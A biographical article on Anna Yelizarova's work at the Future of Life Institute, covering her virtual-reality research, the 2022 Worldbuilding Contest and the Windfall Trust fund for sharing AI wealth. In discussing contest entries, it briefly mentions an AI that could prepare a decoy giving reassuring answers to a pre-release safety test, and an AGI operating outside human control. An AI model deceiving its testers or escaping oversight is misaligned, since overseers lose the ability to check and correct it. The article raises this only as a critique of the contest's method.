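# Anna Yelizarova: career and work at the Future of Life Institute

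## Education, early work and roles at the Future of Life Institute

Anna Yelizarova studied computer science and communication at Stanford University and later led projects at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence and other powerful technologies. Most of her public record concerns two of those projects. The 2022 Worldbuilding Contest invited teams to imagine a good world in 2045 with advanced AI. The Windfall Trust started inside FLI as a plan for a fund that would share the wealth from AI with everyone on earth, and later became a separate nonprofit.

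### FLI and its Futures program

Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014, and its staff directory, *Our people*, lists all five as board members. FLI aims to reduce existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, describes FLI's work as grantmaking, educational outreach and advocacy at the United Nations, in the US government and in European Union institutions. FLI received 1,500 donations between its founding and December 2022. It has also received institutional funding, including $1.9 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy.

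FLI's work covers a wide range of activities. In the FLI podcast episode *Max Tegmark and the FLI Team on 2020 and Existential Risk Reduction* (2021), staff looked back on their work in 2020. Jared Brown highlighted the comments that he and other organisations had drafted on the EU's plans to regulate AI. Max Tegmark highlighted the Future of Life Award, which FLI gives to people who did enormous good but got little credit. The 2020 award went to Bill Foege and Viktor Zhdanov for their part in eradicating smallpox.

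In its announcement *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, FLI wrote that reducing risk is only half of its mission. The other half is to promote uses of the same technologies that benefit all life on Earth, and FLI gave this as the main inspiration for the contest.

Yelizarova works in the Futures program, the part of FLI closest to that second half. The staff directory lists four people in Futures and twenty in policy. Emilia Javorsky, a physician, directs the program. According to the later of two staff biographies, the Future of Life Institute's *Anna Yelizarova*, the program charts possible paths for the future through scenario planning, worldbuilding and institution design. Scenario planning means working out several plausible courses of events and what each would require. Worldbuilding means imagining a detailed, internally consistent world as a way to think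 about the real future. Institution design means drafting the bodies, rules and funding that a particular future would need. The contest was an exercise in worldbuilding, and the Windfall Trust is an attempt at institution design.

Both projects are based on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may arrive within a few decades. In *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, Yelizarova defined AGI as AI that is "at least as good as a human in every task". By this definition, a system that outperforms specialists in mathematics but fails at some ordinary task is not AGI.

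Other definitions of AGI in Yelizarova's work differ slightly. The Future of Life Institute's project page, *The Windfall Trust*, defines AGI as AI that is better than humans at all tasks, including all economically valuable work, so matching humans is not enough. In *The Missing Institution*, her essay on sharing AI wealth, Yelizarova quotes OpenAI's charter, whose goal is systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's definition allows exceptions and ignores tasks that nobody pays for, so a system could satisfy it while falling well short of her own definition from the podcast. This difference matters less for her economic argument, because the scenario in the essay needs only an AI that can do a growing share of paid work.

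### Stanford and the Virtual Human Interaction Lab

The fullest account of her education is the one Yelizarova wrote for *Anna Yelizarova, Future of Life Institute*, her speaker profile at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on high-impact technologies. She has a bachelor's degree in computer science with a focus on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design for them, and a master's degree in communication with a focus on media studies. Yelizarova says she earned both degrees at Stanford, though FLI's later biography names Stanford only for the bachelor's. Neither she nor FLI gives the years.

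Much of her graduate work involved virtual reality. She took media production classes in immersive storytelling, experimented with 360-degree content, and did research for her master's thesis at Stanford's Virtual Human Interaction Lab (VHIL). According to FLI's older staff biography, also titled *Anna Yelizarova*, she studied how people behave in virtual simulations at the lab and helped program and 3D-model the worlds used in its studies.

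Jeremy Bailenson founded the lab in 2003 to study how virtual experiences change the way people see themselves and others, according to Ohio University's *Virtual Human Interaction Lab*. Bailenson has a doctorate in cognitive psychology, according to his Stanford faculty profile, and the lab's questions are mostly psychological. The Virtual Human Interaction Lab says its mission is to understand how people interact in immersive simulations and through digital representations of themselves in games, media and communication systems. Yelizarova's profile repeats the first part of that statement almost word for word.

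The method depends on people reacting to a scene they know is artificial. Stanford Magazine's *The See Change* (2016) describes the lab's best-known demonstration, a virtual walk along a rickety plank over a 30-foot pit. The writer tried it and had to stifle a whimper, even though the plank and pit were only images in a headset.

Researchers use such reactions in experiments. Someone first builds the scene, including the room, the objects, any virtual people, and the code that makes them move and respond. Participants then go through the scene wearing a headset or goggles, and the researchers watch what they do or question them afterwards. Because the scene is software, the researchers can show every participant the same room and the same virtual person, or change one detail for half of them and compare the two groups. Yelizarova's programming and modelling were part of building the scene.

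One of the lab's experiments used augmented reality goggles, which overlay computer-generated images on the real surroundings. Participants saw a virtual person sit on a real chair and afterwards avoided sitting there. Stanford reported that the experience affected their behaviour even after they took the goggles off. Alex Shashkevich (2019), writing for the Stanford News Service, also reported that people in the same research who wore the goggles during a conversation felt less socially connected to their partner. Bailenson's team cautioned that the paper only "scratches the surface" of the social costs and benefits. FLI does not identify the studies for which Yelizarova built worlds, so the chair experiment illustrates the lab's methods and is not a known part of her own work.

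The Virtual Human Interaction Lab has kept to these subjects. Its listed publications for 2026 include a study of virtual scuba diving with harbor seals and two on how people watch 360-degree video, the medium Yelizarova tried out as a student. Her own interests changed. In a shorter profile, the Foresight Institute's *Anna Yelizarova*, she names AI safety and alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), AI governance and ethics, global coordination, technology policy and computational social science. The profile mentions virtual reality only as the subject of her graduate work.

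### Roles at FLI

FLI's two biographies of Yelizarova are undated, but their contents show which came first. The older one describes her, in the present tense, as leading the Worldbuilding Contest. The contest opened on 1 January 2022, and FLI planned to announce the winners on 15 June, so the text probably dates from that year or, since staff pages can go out of date, soon after. The later biography omits the contest and gives her a formal title.

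| Date | Role or work | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February 2022 | Presents the Worldbuilding Contest together with Anthony Aguirre | Future of Life Institute, podcast |
| Undated, probably 2022 or soon after | Manages several projects and "helps with growth"; leads the contest and the Windfall Trust | Future of Life Institute, older staff biography |
| Late 2024 | Contact person for the Windfall Trust while FLI turns it into a separate nonprofit | Future of Life Institute, project page |
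| Undated, later than the older biography | Special Projects Lead in the Futures program; helps with nonprofit incubation, leads the Windfall Trust and oversees research on the economics of AGI | Future of Life Institute, later staff biography |

"Growth", the vaguest item here, could mean a larger audience or a larger organisation. FLI was hiring in early 2022. At the start of the February podcast, the host, Lucas Perry, advertised his own job and four others, including human resources manager and operations specialist. FLI does not explain what Yelizarova contributed to the organisation's growth.

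The "nonprofit incubation" in the later biography means developing a new organisation inside an existing one until it can operate independently, as FLI was doing with the Windfall Trust by late 2024. The research on the economic effects of building AGI supports the same project. The two biographies show a move from a general post with several unrelated duties to a specialised one, with most of the named work on economics and institutions.

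### When she joined

None of her biographies includes the date she joined FLI, any earlier job or an account of how FLI recruited her. The notes to a joint interview with Aguirre on the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast* cover only her degrees. The remaining evidence is indirect and varies considerably in quality.

The earliest plausible evidence of Yelizarova's work at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) comes from its website, which lists pages by author. The pages under her name include newsletters dated 5 August and 5 September 2020, profiles of all five founders dated 11 and 12 August 2020, and profiles of four other people, including the policy staff Mark Brakel and Risto Uuk, dated between July and October 2021. At face value, these pages suggest that she looked after the website, and perhaps the newsletter, from the summer of 2020 onwards.

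Further down the same list, however, the Future of Life Institute credits her with pages for the Future of Life Awards of 2017, 2018 and 2019. These pages are not evidence that Yelizarova worked at FLI in 2017, because whoever made them evidently chose the dates to fit the awards and could have done so years later. The 2017 award honoured Vasili Arkhipov's refusal to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo on 27 October 1962, and its page is dated 27 October. The 2018 award honoured Stanislav Petrov's decision to treat a missile warning as a false alarm on 26 September 1983, and its page is dated 26 September.

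This also weakens the evidence from the newsletters, since a newsletter keeps its date of issue no matter when someone uploads it. The founders' profiles are better evidence. No event on 11 or 12 August 2020 would explain that date on a profile of Max Tegmark, so it is probably when someone created the page. But that person may not have been Yelizarova, because website administrators often transfer old pages to a current employee's account when a colleague leaves or when they rebuild the site. August 2020 is therefore only a possible starting date.

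Yelizarova was not among the seven speakers on the team podcast of 8 January 2021 (Tegmark, Aguirre, Javorsky, Brown, Perry, David Nicholson and Tucker Davey). But the Future of Life Institute billed them only as members of its core team, not as the whole of it, and three of the five founders were also absent. A junior colleague who handled the website could easily have been on the team without taking part.

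The earliest firm evidence of Yelizarova's work at FLI is the podcast of 9 February 2022, in which Perry introduced her as part of FLI and she talked about "our coworkers" and their interest in storytelling. The contest had been open since 1 January, with its rules and prizes settled, and Perry said that Yelizarova and Aguirre had both put "a ton of time" into it. Her work on the contest must therefore have begun in 2021 at the latest.

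## The 2022 Worldbuilding Contest

Worldbuilding comes from fiction. Before telling stories in an invented world, a novelist or film studio works out its politics, technology and history so that the stories are consistent with one another. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute co-founder who worked on the contest with Yelizarova, used Star Wars as an example on the institute's February 2022 podcast. In Star Wars, faster-than-light travel is easy, AI has advanced no further than human-level robots, and viewers would be surprised if something from Star Trek appeared.

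Researchers who study the future also use worldbuilding. According to *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a paper that builds long-range scenarios of human civilisation, the method adds enough detail to a scenario for people to immerse themselves in it. They can then judge whether they would want that future and may notice assumptions about the present that they had never questioned.

Aguirre used self-driving cars to illustrate how such detail raises policy questions. It is easy to predict that these cars will exist, but a writer whose character rides home in one has to decide who owns the car, what happens if the character is drunk, and whether the car spies on its passengers. Lawmakers would have to answer the same questions.

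FLI had tried worldbuilding once before, at its Augmented Intelligence Summit in Scotts Valley, California, from 28 to 31 March 2019. Aguirre recalled that about 40 or 50 people took part. *AIS Program* (Gronlund, 2019) describes the exercises. Small groups invented a character and described a day in that character's life on "Earth 2045". They then worked out the systems such a world would need, in areas like healthcare, education and economic justice. Red teams attacked the imagined world while blue teams defended it, and on the last two days participants developed proposals for moving towards that world.

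Aguirre credited the summit with the idea of an AI assistant that has a fiduciary duty to its user. Like a doctor or lawyer, the assistant would be legally required to act in that person's interest instead of secretly serving a company. He said the idea had led to two published papers. Yelizarova had helped build virtual worlds at Stanford, but she is not listed among the organisers or featured speakers on the Future of Life Institute's *Augmented Intelligence Summit* page, so the method probably reached the contest through Aguirre.

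### Rules, entries and prizes

The Future of Life Institute set seven ground rules for every entry:

- The year is 2045.
- AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
- The US, the EU and China maintain a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- The world has escaped major war and every other global catastrophe.
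- Life is not dystopian, and people have good reason for optimism.

Yelizarova said that FLI chose 2045 because most people alive in 2022 could expect to see it. A more distant date would have let entrants reinvent almost everything. Aguirre said the rules about geopolitics were cautious because FLI wanted AI to be the one large change and the rest of the world to stay fairly familiar. He admitted that this created a tension, since machines that could do most human jobs were unlikely to leave the world as it was. Part of the entrants' task was to explain how the world could have such machines and still be familiar.

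An entry had four parts. The timeline ran from 2022 to 2045, and for each year it needed at least two events, such as a treaty or an invention, and one data point, such as a change in GDP. A full timeline therefore had about seventy items. FLI disqualified anyone who covered fewer than ten years. Entrants also wrote two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in someone's life in 2045. They answered fourteen prompts, nearly all in under 250 words. FLI asked, for example, how AGI had stayed safe, how the world had avoided an AI arms race, whether wealth had become more or less equal, and which new social institution had played an important role. The last part was an original piece of art, music, video or other non-text media.

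The contest opened on 1 January 2022 and closed to entries on 15 April. FLI planned to name 20 finalists on 15 May, take public comments for a month and announce the winners on 15 June. Jones (2022) announced the winners in the *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* on 1 July, about two weeks later than planned and a day after one of the winning teams had published its own news.

To encourage people to work together, FLI increased the prize for larger teams. A team of five received double.

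| Prize | Number | One person | Team of five | Each member of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| Second | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| Third | 5 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $800 |
| Fourth | 10 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $400 |

Doubling the $20,000 first prize for teams gave each member of a winning team of five $8,000 instead of $4,000, if they split it equally. A solo winner would have received $20,000, so on money alone, joining a team of five made sense only if the team was at least two and a half times as likely to win.

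The judges could also give up to five discretionary prizes of up to $2,000 each, for instance for a film they loved in an otherwise losing entry. The listed prizes come to $70,000, or $140,000 if teams of five had won all of them. *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports the higher figure as the maximum.

### Why Yelizarova wanted hopeful futures

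Arguing for the contest, Aguirre said that people plan their own lives around careers and families, but society mostly goes wherever technology and capitalism take it. He thought a picture of a good 2045 would give people something to aim for, even if the real 2045 turned out differently. He compared thinking only about disasters to a parent imagining every accident that could happen to a child and never considering the child's opportunities.

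Yelizarova said that imagining a hopeful future was much harder than imagining everything that could go wrong, because a detailed good future needs "answers to some of the most pressing challenges of our time". A writer can create a dystopia from a single failure, but a story about a good 2045 with AGI has to explain how governments avoided an arms race and how developers gave AGI goals that match human ones. Yelizarova mentioned both problems to IEEE Spectrum.

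She also worried about the effect of so many dystopias in films and books. She said on the podcast that people would be more motivated to work towards the future if they had a better relationship with it. She gave no evidence for this, and described it to IEEE Spectrum only as something she wondered about. She said FLI wanted to show futures that were "not dystopian, so people have something to work toward", but was not promoting utopia.

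FLI had a related concern about its own messaging. It argued in its launch post that vivid pictures of danger can make people react to the possibility of a disaster and ignore how likely it is, and that they may then oppose a technology altogether. FLI hoped the winning worlds would give it something positive to say alongside its warnings.

Yelizarova wanted to hear from people outside FLI's community, including artists, writers and scientists in other fields. She expected them to disagree about what a good future is, and considered hearing their views part of the contest's purpose. She also hoped for ideas that FLI could use. If entrants proposed new institutions, she told IEEE Spectrum, "those can become actual policy efforts we can pursue in the real world". Aguirre had seen this happen with the fiduciary assistant in 2019.

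She also presented the contest in a talk, "World Building Wonderful Worlds with AI", at the Foresight Institute's Vision Weekend France in 2022, and discussed it with Aguirre in a special episode of the institute's *Existential Hope Podcast*.

### The winning worlds

FLI received 144 entries from 352 people in 44 countries, according to its *Worldbuilding competition* page. Entries averaged about 2.4 people each, so the larger prizes for teams did not lead to many groups of five.

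Mako Yass of Auckland, a solo entrant, won first prize for a world called *To Light*. An AI-designed pill called Brightmoss cures most diseases and greatly extends life, and drones shaped like doves deliver it for free. People can undergo "tempering", which transfers a mind into a stronger and more flexible form. Every human owns an equal share of humanity's future resources. Some people move into space and build huge structures around the sun, while others refuse the pill and live in low-tech communities. Yass regarded each death among these holdouts as a tragedy but thought a good future had to leave room for such people.

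He later discussed the world on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Imagine*. In his account of how AGI became safe, researchers testing a new system before its release find a way to read its predictions of what will happen afterwards. It predicts that humans will be extinct within 50 years. The shock leads countries to form a global alliance, whose best thinkers build a safe AGI together in secure virtual spaces.

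One of the two second prizes went to seven researchers from two Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) names their world *Meraki*, but CSER and FLI later called it *Core Central*. Its most powerful AI runs on an underground supercomputer in Marie Byrd Land, an unclaimed part of Antarctica, and directs a network of continental and regional systems called Cores. Most people rarely notice the Cores and instead deal with Avatars, friendly and often embodied AIs that work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats.

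A new United Nations agency, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, checks that Core Central takes the values of many cultures into account. Its obvious weakness is that an AI system created it and some of its officers are Avatars, which receive instructions from the Cores they are supposed to check. The team considered a vast increase in funding for alignment research from the late 2020s more important than the agency to the safe arrival of AGI.

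The other second-place world, *Crossing Points*, is much closer to the present. AIs debate philosophy on television and shops sell hybrid 3D-printed meat, but human nature has not changed. Its five-person team included academics from Bristol and Edinburgh and a British civil servant, and wrote about people whom designers of new technology had overlooked, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023). Under FLI's prize scale, a team of that size earned $20,000.

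The third-place entries included *AI for the People*, in which lawmakers are chosen by lot and an AI lets humans talk with animals, and the darker *Hall of Mirrors*. In the Future of Life Institute's summary of *Hall of Mirrors*, medicine and therapy improve greatly, but inequality persists and AI splits society into media bubbles with irreconcilable views. The judges evidently accepted that a world with serious problems could still be "not dystopian".

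The contest only partly achieved Yelizarova's aim of reaching new people. Entrants came from 44 countries, and the finalists included a team of three from Nairobi. But the Cambridge team came from a centre that studies the same risks as FLI, and one of the centre's researchers, Shahar Avin, was on the programme of the 2019 summit.

### Assuming that AI was kept safe

The ground rules specified a good outcome, and entrants had to explain how it came about. Readers of the launch post soon objected. One commenter expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a couple of years of AGI, followed by a technological singularity, change so fast that the world becomes unrecognisable. On that view, no story could follow the rules and still be plausible. Another reader feared that the contest would spread wrong assumptions, and a third found it strange that AGI would not upset the balance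 of power.

One of the people responsible for the rules replied that FLI wanted a scenario that was "interesting (AGI) but not too interesting". The organiser argued that a fast transition was not guaranteed, citing the forecasting site Metaculus, which then gave about a 20% chance of a gap of more than 60 months. This is a weak defence, because the rules require at least five years of AGI in a recognisable world, and the organiser's own figure made a gap that long unlikely.

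A different commenter defended the rules by assuming gradual progress, in which the world economy doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. Doubling in eight years means growth of about 9% a year. If "AGI" means the AI that exists when growth reaches 9%, and this happens halfway through the eight years, then four years of that doubling remain, followed by two years for the next one. The singularity then comes at least six years after AGI, which satisfies the five-year rule. But an AI that helps the economy grow by 9% may still be worse than humans at many tasks, so this defence requires a looser definition of AGI than Yelizarova's. The critic also replied that even this slower path would cause major geopolitical disruption.

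In an edit to the post, FLI said it designed the rules to focus entrants on how to avoid wars, catastrophes and upsets of power as AGI arrives. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the scenario is unlikely. FLI stressed that worldbuilding is not prediction, and people can learn from planning for a success they do not expect. Yass said he entered mainly because others called the requirements impossible and he saw "holes" in their argument.

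The more serious problem is that the contest could not show whether an entrant's explanation would work. The explanations differed widely. Yass relied on reading an AI's expectations before its release. The Nairobi team imagined raising AGIs like human infants, in a caring environment, and expected them to develop a human-like capacity for moral knowledge. Rebecca Rapple, another finalist, imagined an AGI outside direct human control that people trust because it says it loves every soul. *Timeline to 2045*, by the blogger dw2 (2022), credited a global safety project built around a set of "Singularity Principles".

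These answers cannot all be good safety plans, and a story can make any of them succeed. Judges could check whether an entry was consistent and believable, but a consistent story about a safe AI is easy to write if the author decides how the AI behaves. Yass recognised that an AI expecting his proposed test could prepare a decoy that gives reassuring answers, and he did not know how to prevent this. The 2019 summit had red teams assigned to attack the imagined world, while the contest had only judges and a month of public comments.

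The method is better suited to questions about institutions, such as who should own or inspect a new technology. Readers can compare such proposals with existing bodies and look for conflicts of interest, as with the Avatars in *Core Central*. A 250-word answer will not settle the technical question of whether an AI's stated expectations are honest.

Yelizarova said on the podcast that FLI was "not pushing for any particular future", and according to the episode notes for the later series, the ideas are not FLI-endorsed positions. The rules still excluded some futures, such as one in which countries had agreed not to build AGI, although some people would call that the best outcome.

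### What happened to the entries

FLI later used the entries in *Imagine a World*, a 2023 podcast series in which Guillaume Riesen interviewed the creators of eight winning worlds. The second episode appeared on 5 September and the eighth and last on 17 October. CSER reports that Lara Mani, John Burden and Henry Shevlin spoke for the *Core Central* team.

FLI and the Writers Guild of America East also partnered in the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, run by Hollywood, Health & Society, an organisation that works with screenwriters. Entrants wrote the pilot episode of a television series set in a plausible and positive future. Jones called this a follow-up to the Worldbuilding Contest, but writers had to invent their own worlds rather than adapt the winning ones. According to the Foresight Institute's *Why Worldbuilding?*, Aguirre later taught a session of a worldbuilding course about 2045.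 This too reused the contest's method but not its entries.

There is less evidence that entries led to real policies, as Yelizarova had hoped. FLI's project page mentions the podcast and other media work as follow-up, but no law, institution or policy campaign that began with an entry. The closest match in subject is the Windfall Trust, since Riesen said that many of the worlds included some form of universal basic income, which is close to the Trust's aim. But FLI's older biography of Yelizarova describes her as leading the contest and the Trust at the same time, so the similarity is not evidence that the Trust grew out of the entries.

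## The Windfall Trust, from FLI project to separate nonprofit

The idea behind the Windfall Trust came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign a legal commitment to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. Companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of such profits. The paper set out how much a company would owe, but not who would hold the money or how it would reach people. Yelizarova's project at FLI took up those questions.

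### How the Windfall Clause works

O'Keefe and colleagues defined a windfall as profits that a company could not earn without a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough in AI. They measured it against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so the thresholds would rise with the world economy. Their suggested rates work like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its bracket. Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

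| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate | Company's profits in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would owe $488.12 billion for the year, a little under 10% of its profits.

FLI and Yelizarova usually give the threshold as 1% of world GDP, but in the original brackets small payments, at a rate of 1%, start at 0.1% of world GDP. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to pay something as they approached a windfall, to show that they meant to keep the promise and to test the system. World output is now a little over $100 trillion a year, so the 1% rate would start at a little over $100 billion of annual profit, roughly what the most profitable technology companies earn today. The 20% rate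 would start at more than $1 trillion, which no company is close to earning.

A company might sign because a windfall is unlikely, which makes the promise cheap. O'Keefe and colleagues gave their example company a 1% chance of reaching those profits and assumed that it would then owe $488 billion every year forever. They put the cost in today's terms at $649 million, about 60% more than the cash donations of Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015. Their figure looks too low, because discounting the payments from 2060 back to 2019 at their stated rate of 10% a year gives about $1 billion, or two and a half times Gilead's donations. A very large technology company could still afford that.

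The low expected cost also matters legally. American courts give managers wide freedom over corporate donations and judge a decision by what managers could expect when they made it. The researchers compared the Clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year, and he eventually made more than $5.3 billion from the options. The options were reasonable pay when Facebook granted them, and by the same logic a pledge to donate hundreds of billions could be reasonable when a company signs it.

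O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxing windfall profits might be better overall. They argued that the Clause would be easier to start, because it requires persuading individual companies instead of political majorities, and would be better able to send money across borders. They also worried that companies would use loopholes or creative accounting to avoid paying, a weakness Yelizarova later stressed. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies how to govern technology, objected to the approach more broadly. Its *Predistribution over Redistribution* argued for spreading the opportunity to benefit from AI early on, because sharing profits afterwards may not be enough to include people economically and politically.

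### A fund that belongs to everyone

The Oxford researchers suggested that the body distributing the money should use it effectively, be accountable for its decisions, have the public's trust, and be acceptable to the AI companies that had to sign. These criteria could easily conflict, since the companies might prefer a body they could influence, which the public might distrust for that reason. The researchers left the design to future work.

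Yelizarova presented FLI's answer at a Foresight Institute workshop in San Francisco on 4 and 5 October 2022. According to Duettmann and King's summary of her talk in *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop* (2022), the Windfall Trust would manage the money from the Clause, and its assets would belong to all of humanity. It would pay a basic income to the poorest people first and gradually raise the minimum income guaranteed to everyone covered.

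In the 2060 example, if the trust divided $488 billion equally among ten billion people, each would get about $49 a year. If it paid only the poorest billion at first, each would get $488, a large sum for someone living on two dollars a day. As more money came in, the trust could raise the floor and include more people.

Paying the poorest first would conflict somewhat with the idea of common ownership. On its project page for the trust, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) imagined that everyone born on earth would be entitled to a share of the fund's "corpus", meaning its capital. But an office worker in Germany might own a share for decades without receiving anything. FLI left open whether the worker could sell the share, leave it to their children or vote on how the trust was run.

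The legal form was another problem. A fund owned by every human being has no obvious home country, and it might have to wait decades for its main source of money. Yelizarova worked on this at the workshop with two others. According to Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, they were Silke Elrifai, a lawyer and mathematician who advises blockchain projects, and Michael Freedman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics. They listed five legal forms to investigate:

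- a Swiss association, which they considered quick and easy to set up as a prototype
- a trust in Guernsey
- a company limited by guarantee in Gibraltar
- a similar company in Singapore
- a waqf, a permanent endowment under Islamic law

A trust and a waqf both separate control of the assets from the right to benefit from them. A company limited by guarantee typically has no shareholders to receive dividends, only members who promise to contribute a small sum if it fails. All three could hold money for other people, but none was designed for eight billion beneficiaries.

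The group estimated that the work would cost about 100,000 (they gave no currency), assuming lawyers worked for free and excluding money for the fund itself. They thought a first prototype would take a year and a more sophisticated version over five years. The first milestones were to finish a paper and set up a legal entity that could pass donations to partners already working on distribution. This would let the trust start helping people before any company had earned a windfall. If no windfall ever came, the project would still leave behind a system for paying a global basic income.

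Any such system also has to prevent people from claiming twice. Remco Bloemen of Worldcoin, which scans people's eyes to verify that each is a unique person, spoke about this problem at the same workshop. Duettmann and King reported that Worldcoin hoped to use its scans to pay a basic income to more than a million people, but they did not report any plan for the trust to use the scans.

The design was still unfinished in late 2024, when FLI wrote that it had been researching a roadmap covering the trust's legal and financial structure, investments, payment method, governance and funding. FLI was turning the project into a separate nonprofit with its own team of experts. It did not mention a working prototype, although the 2022 estimate for building one was only a year.

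### Adrian Brown and the new organisation

Adrian Brown runs the Windfall Trust, which is separate from FLI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, introduced him as the trust's founder and CEO in the notes to its podcast *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*. His background is in government. He co-founded the Centre for Public Impact, a nonprofit that works to make governments more effective, and led it as it grew to about 70 staff, according to the International Anti-Corruption Conference's speaker profile, *Adrian Brown*.

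Neither CSIS nor the conference mentions that the project began at FLI. "Founder" is accurate if it refers to the independent nonprofit, but Yelizarova was leading a project with the same name in 2022, before FLI started to separate it.

CSIS and the conference both call the Windfall Trust a policy accelerator, an organisation that helps develop policy ideas and bring them to governments. The nonprofit's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of policies for dealing with economic disruption from AI, covering both sudden job losses and a long-term future in which human labour loses most of its economic power. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, names worker retraining and universal basic capital as examples in a piece titled *Windfall Policy Atlas*. Universal basic capital means giving everyone a stake in productive assets, so it is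 close to the original trust.

The nonprofit also publishes a biweekly newsletter on the economics of AI. *New AI Economics Brief Issue 1*, an EA Forum post, announced the first issue and credits Deric Cheng as one of its two authors. That issue discusses the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance work and came out in October 2025, so the newsletter began that month or later.

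Its other main activity is running workshops about possible economic futures. In a 2026 job advert, *Events Producer*, Windfall Trust offered $95,000 to $125,000 for someone to organise them in several cities and continents. The advert described small meetings where economists, AI researchers, policymakers and civil society leaders consider what governments should do in each possible future.

### The July 2026 workshop

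On 29 and 30 July 2026, the Windfall Trust ran one of these meetings in Washington with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups. According to the Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, 46 people attended. About a third were from industry, including leading AI companies, and most of the others were from unions and civil society.

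The participants considered two versions of 2030. In the "Slow" version, AI improves gradually, leaving people with fewer working hours than they want and less predictable earnings. In the "Fast" version, jobs disappear faster than new ones are created. The organisers asked which policies would be worth starting in 2026 in either case. Small groups revised a list of proposals and then voted for the most promising, with separate discussions for the United States and the rest of the world.

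Participants in the US discussions more strongly supported higher taxes on AI wealth, more collective bargaining, better unemployment insurance, more training, and public services that do not depend on having a job. Participants in the global discussions favoured open-source AI models trained on local data, worker protections in government purchasing, a voice for workers in how employers use AI, and better data on jobs. The Partnership on AI did not list a global fund or cross-border payments to individuals among the more popular proposals. Some US participants also opposed government ownership of stakes in leading AI companies, another way of sharing the companies' wealth.

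The participants disagreed about whether to set triggers in advance, such as expanding unemployment insurance automatically once job losses reach a certain level. The Windfall Clause is a similar trigger based on profits. Opponents answered that governments have historically created such policies only after a crisis forced them to. Many participants also feared that the proposals were too small for the "Fast" future. FLI had designed the original trust for roughly that situation, so a more ambitious plan may still be needed even though the workshop's list was modest.

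The organisers planned two reports. The Windfall Trust would lead the one on the scenarios, due in fall 2026, and the Partnership on AI would lead the one on recommendations.

### From one fund to many policies

The nonprofit's goals have changed considerably since FLI started the project. In 2022 Yelizarova's group wanted to create legal entities that could receive money under the Windfall Clause and pay a global basic income. In late 2024 FLI still described a single fund for all of humanity, and argued that retraining and temporary safety nets would probably not be enough if AI caused widespread joblessness.

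When it launched the Policy Atlas, the Windfall Trust instead wrote that governments "will need a concrete game plan". It offered to help develop preparedness plans for individual countries and did not mention a global fund. The policies it collects now include retraining, which FLI had considered inadequate for the worst case. The trust's stated mission is still to spread the economic benefits of AI widely and prevent a few actors from capturing them.

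In 2022, the global fund was the whole project. The nonprofit has not abandoned the idea, since it published Yelizarova's essay on a global dividend, but it introduced the essay as exploring "one direction of her recent research".

The new approach has a practical advantage because governments can use advice on unemployment insurance or taxes now, while the original fund would have depended on donations until a company earned a windfall. However, FLI had worried most about countries without the tax revenue to support people who lose their jobs. The global fund would have given these countries money, which a national plan does not do.

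### Yelizarova's present position

FLI and the Windfall Trust describe Yelizarova's role differently. FLI's staff directory listed her as Special Projects Lead in May 2026. Her FLI profile, still online in October 2026, gives the same title and adds that she "currently leads the Windfall Trust initiative". The Windfall Trust calls her "a founding researcher" in the introduction to her essay.

FLI's statement that she leads the trust is probably out of date. It fits the period when the trust was an FLI project, and FLI may not have updated the profile after the separation. CSIS, the anti-corruption conference and Bloomberg CityLab's *Adrian Brown* all name Brown as chief executive. Yelizarova thanked Brown for comments on her essay, so they were in contact by the time the nonprofit called her a founding researcher. If she had been leading it then, the nonprofit would probably have said so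 in its introduction. She could still lead some remaining FLI work on the subject, but that would not make her head of the separate nonprofit.

Her FLI job title is more likely to be current because it appears in both the staff directory and her profile. She probably still worked at FLI in 2026, though organisations sometimes leave former employees on their websites. Her position at the Windfall Trust is less certain. "Founding researcher" means she was involved at the beginning, but the essay is undated and the title could describe a current job, a part-time role or past work.

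## Her argument for a global dividend

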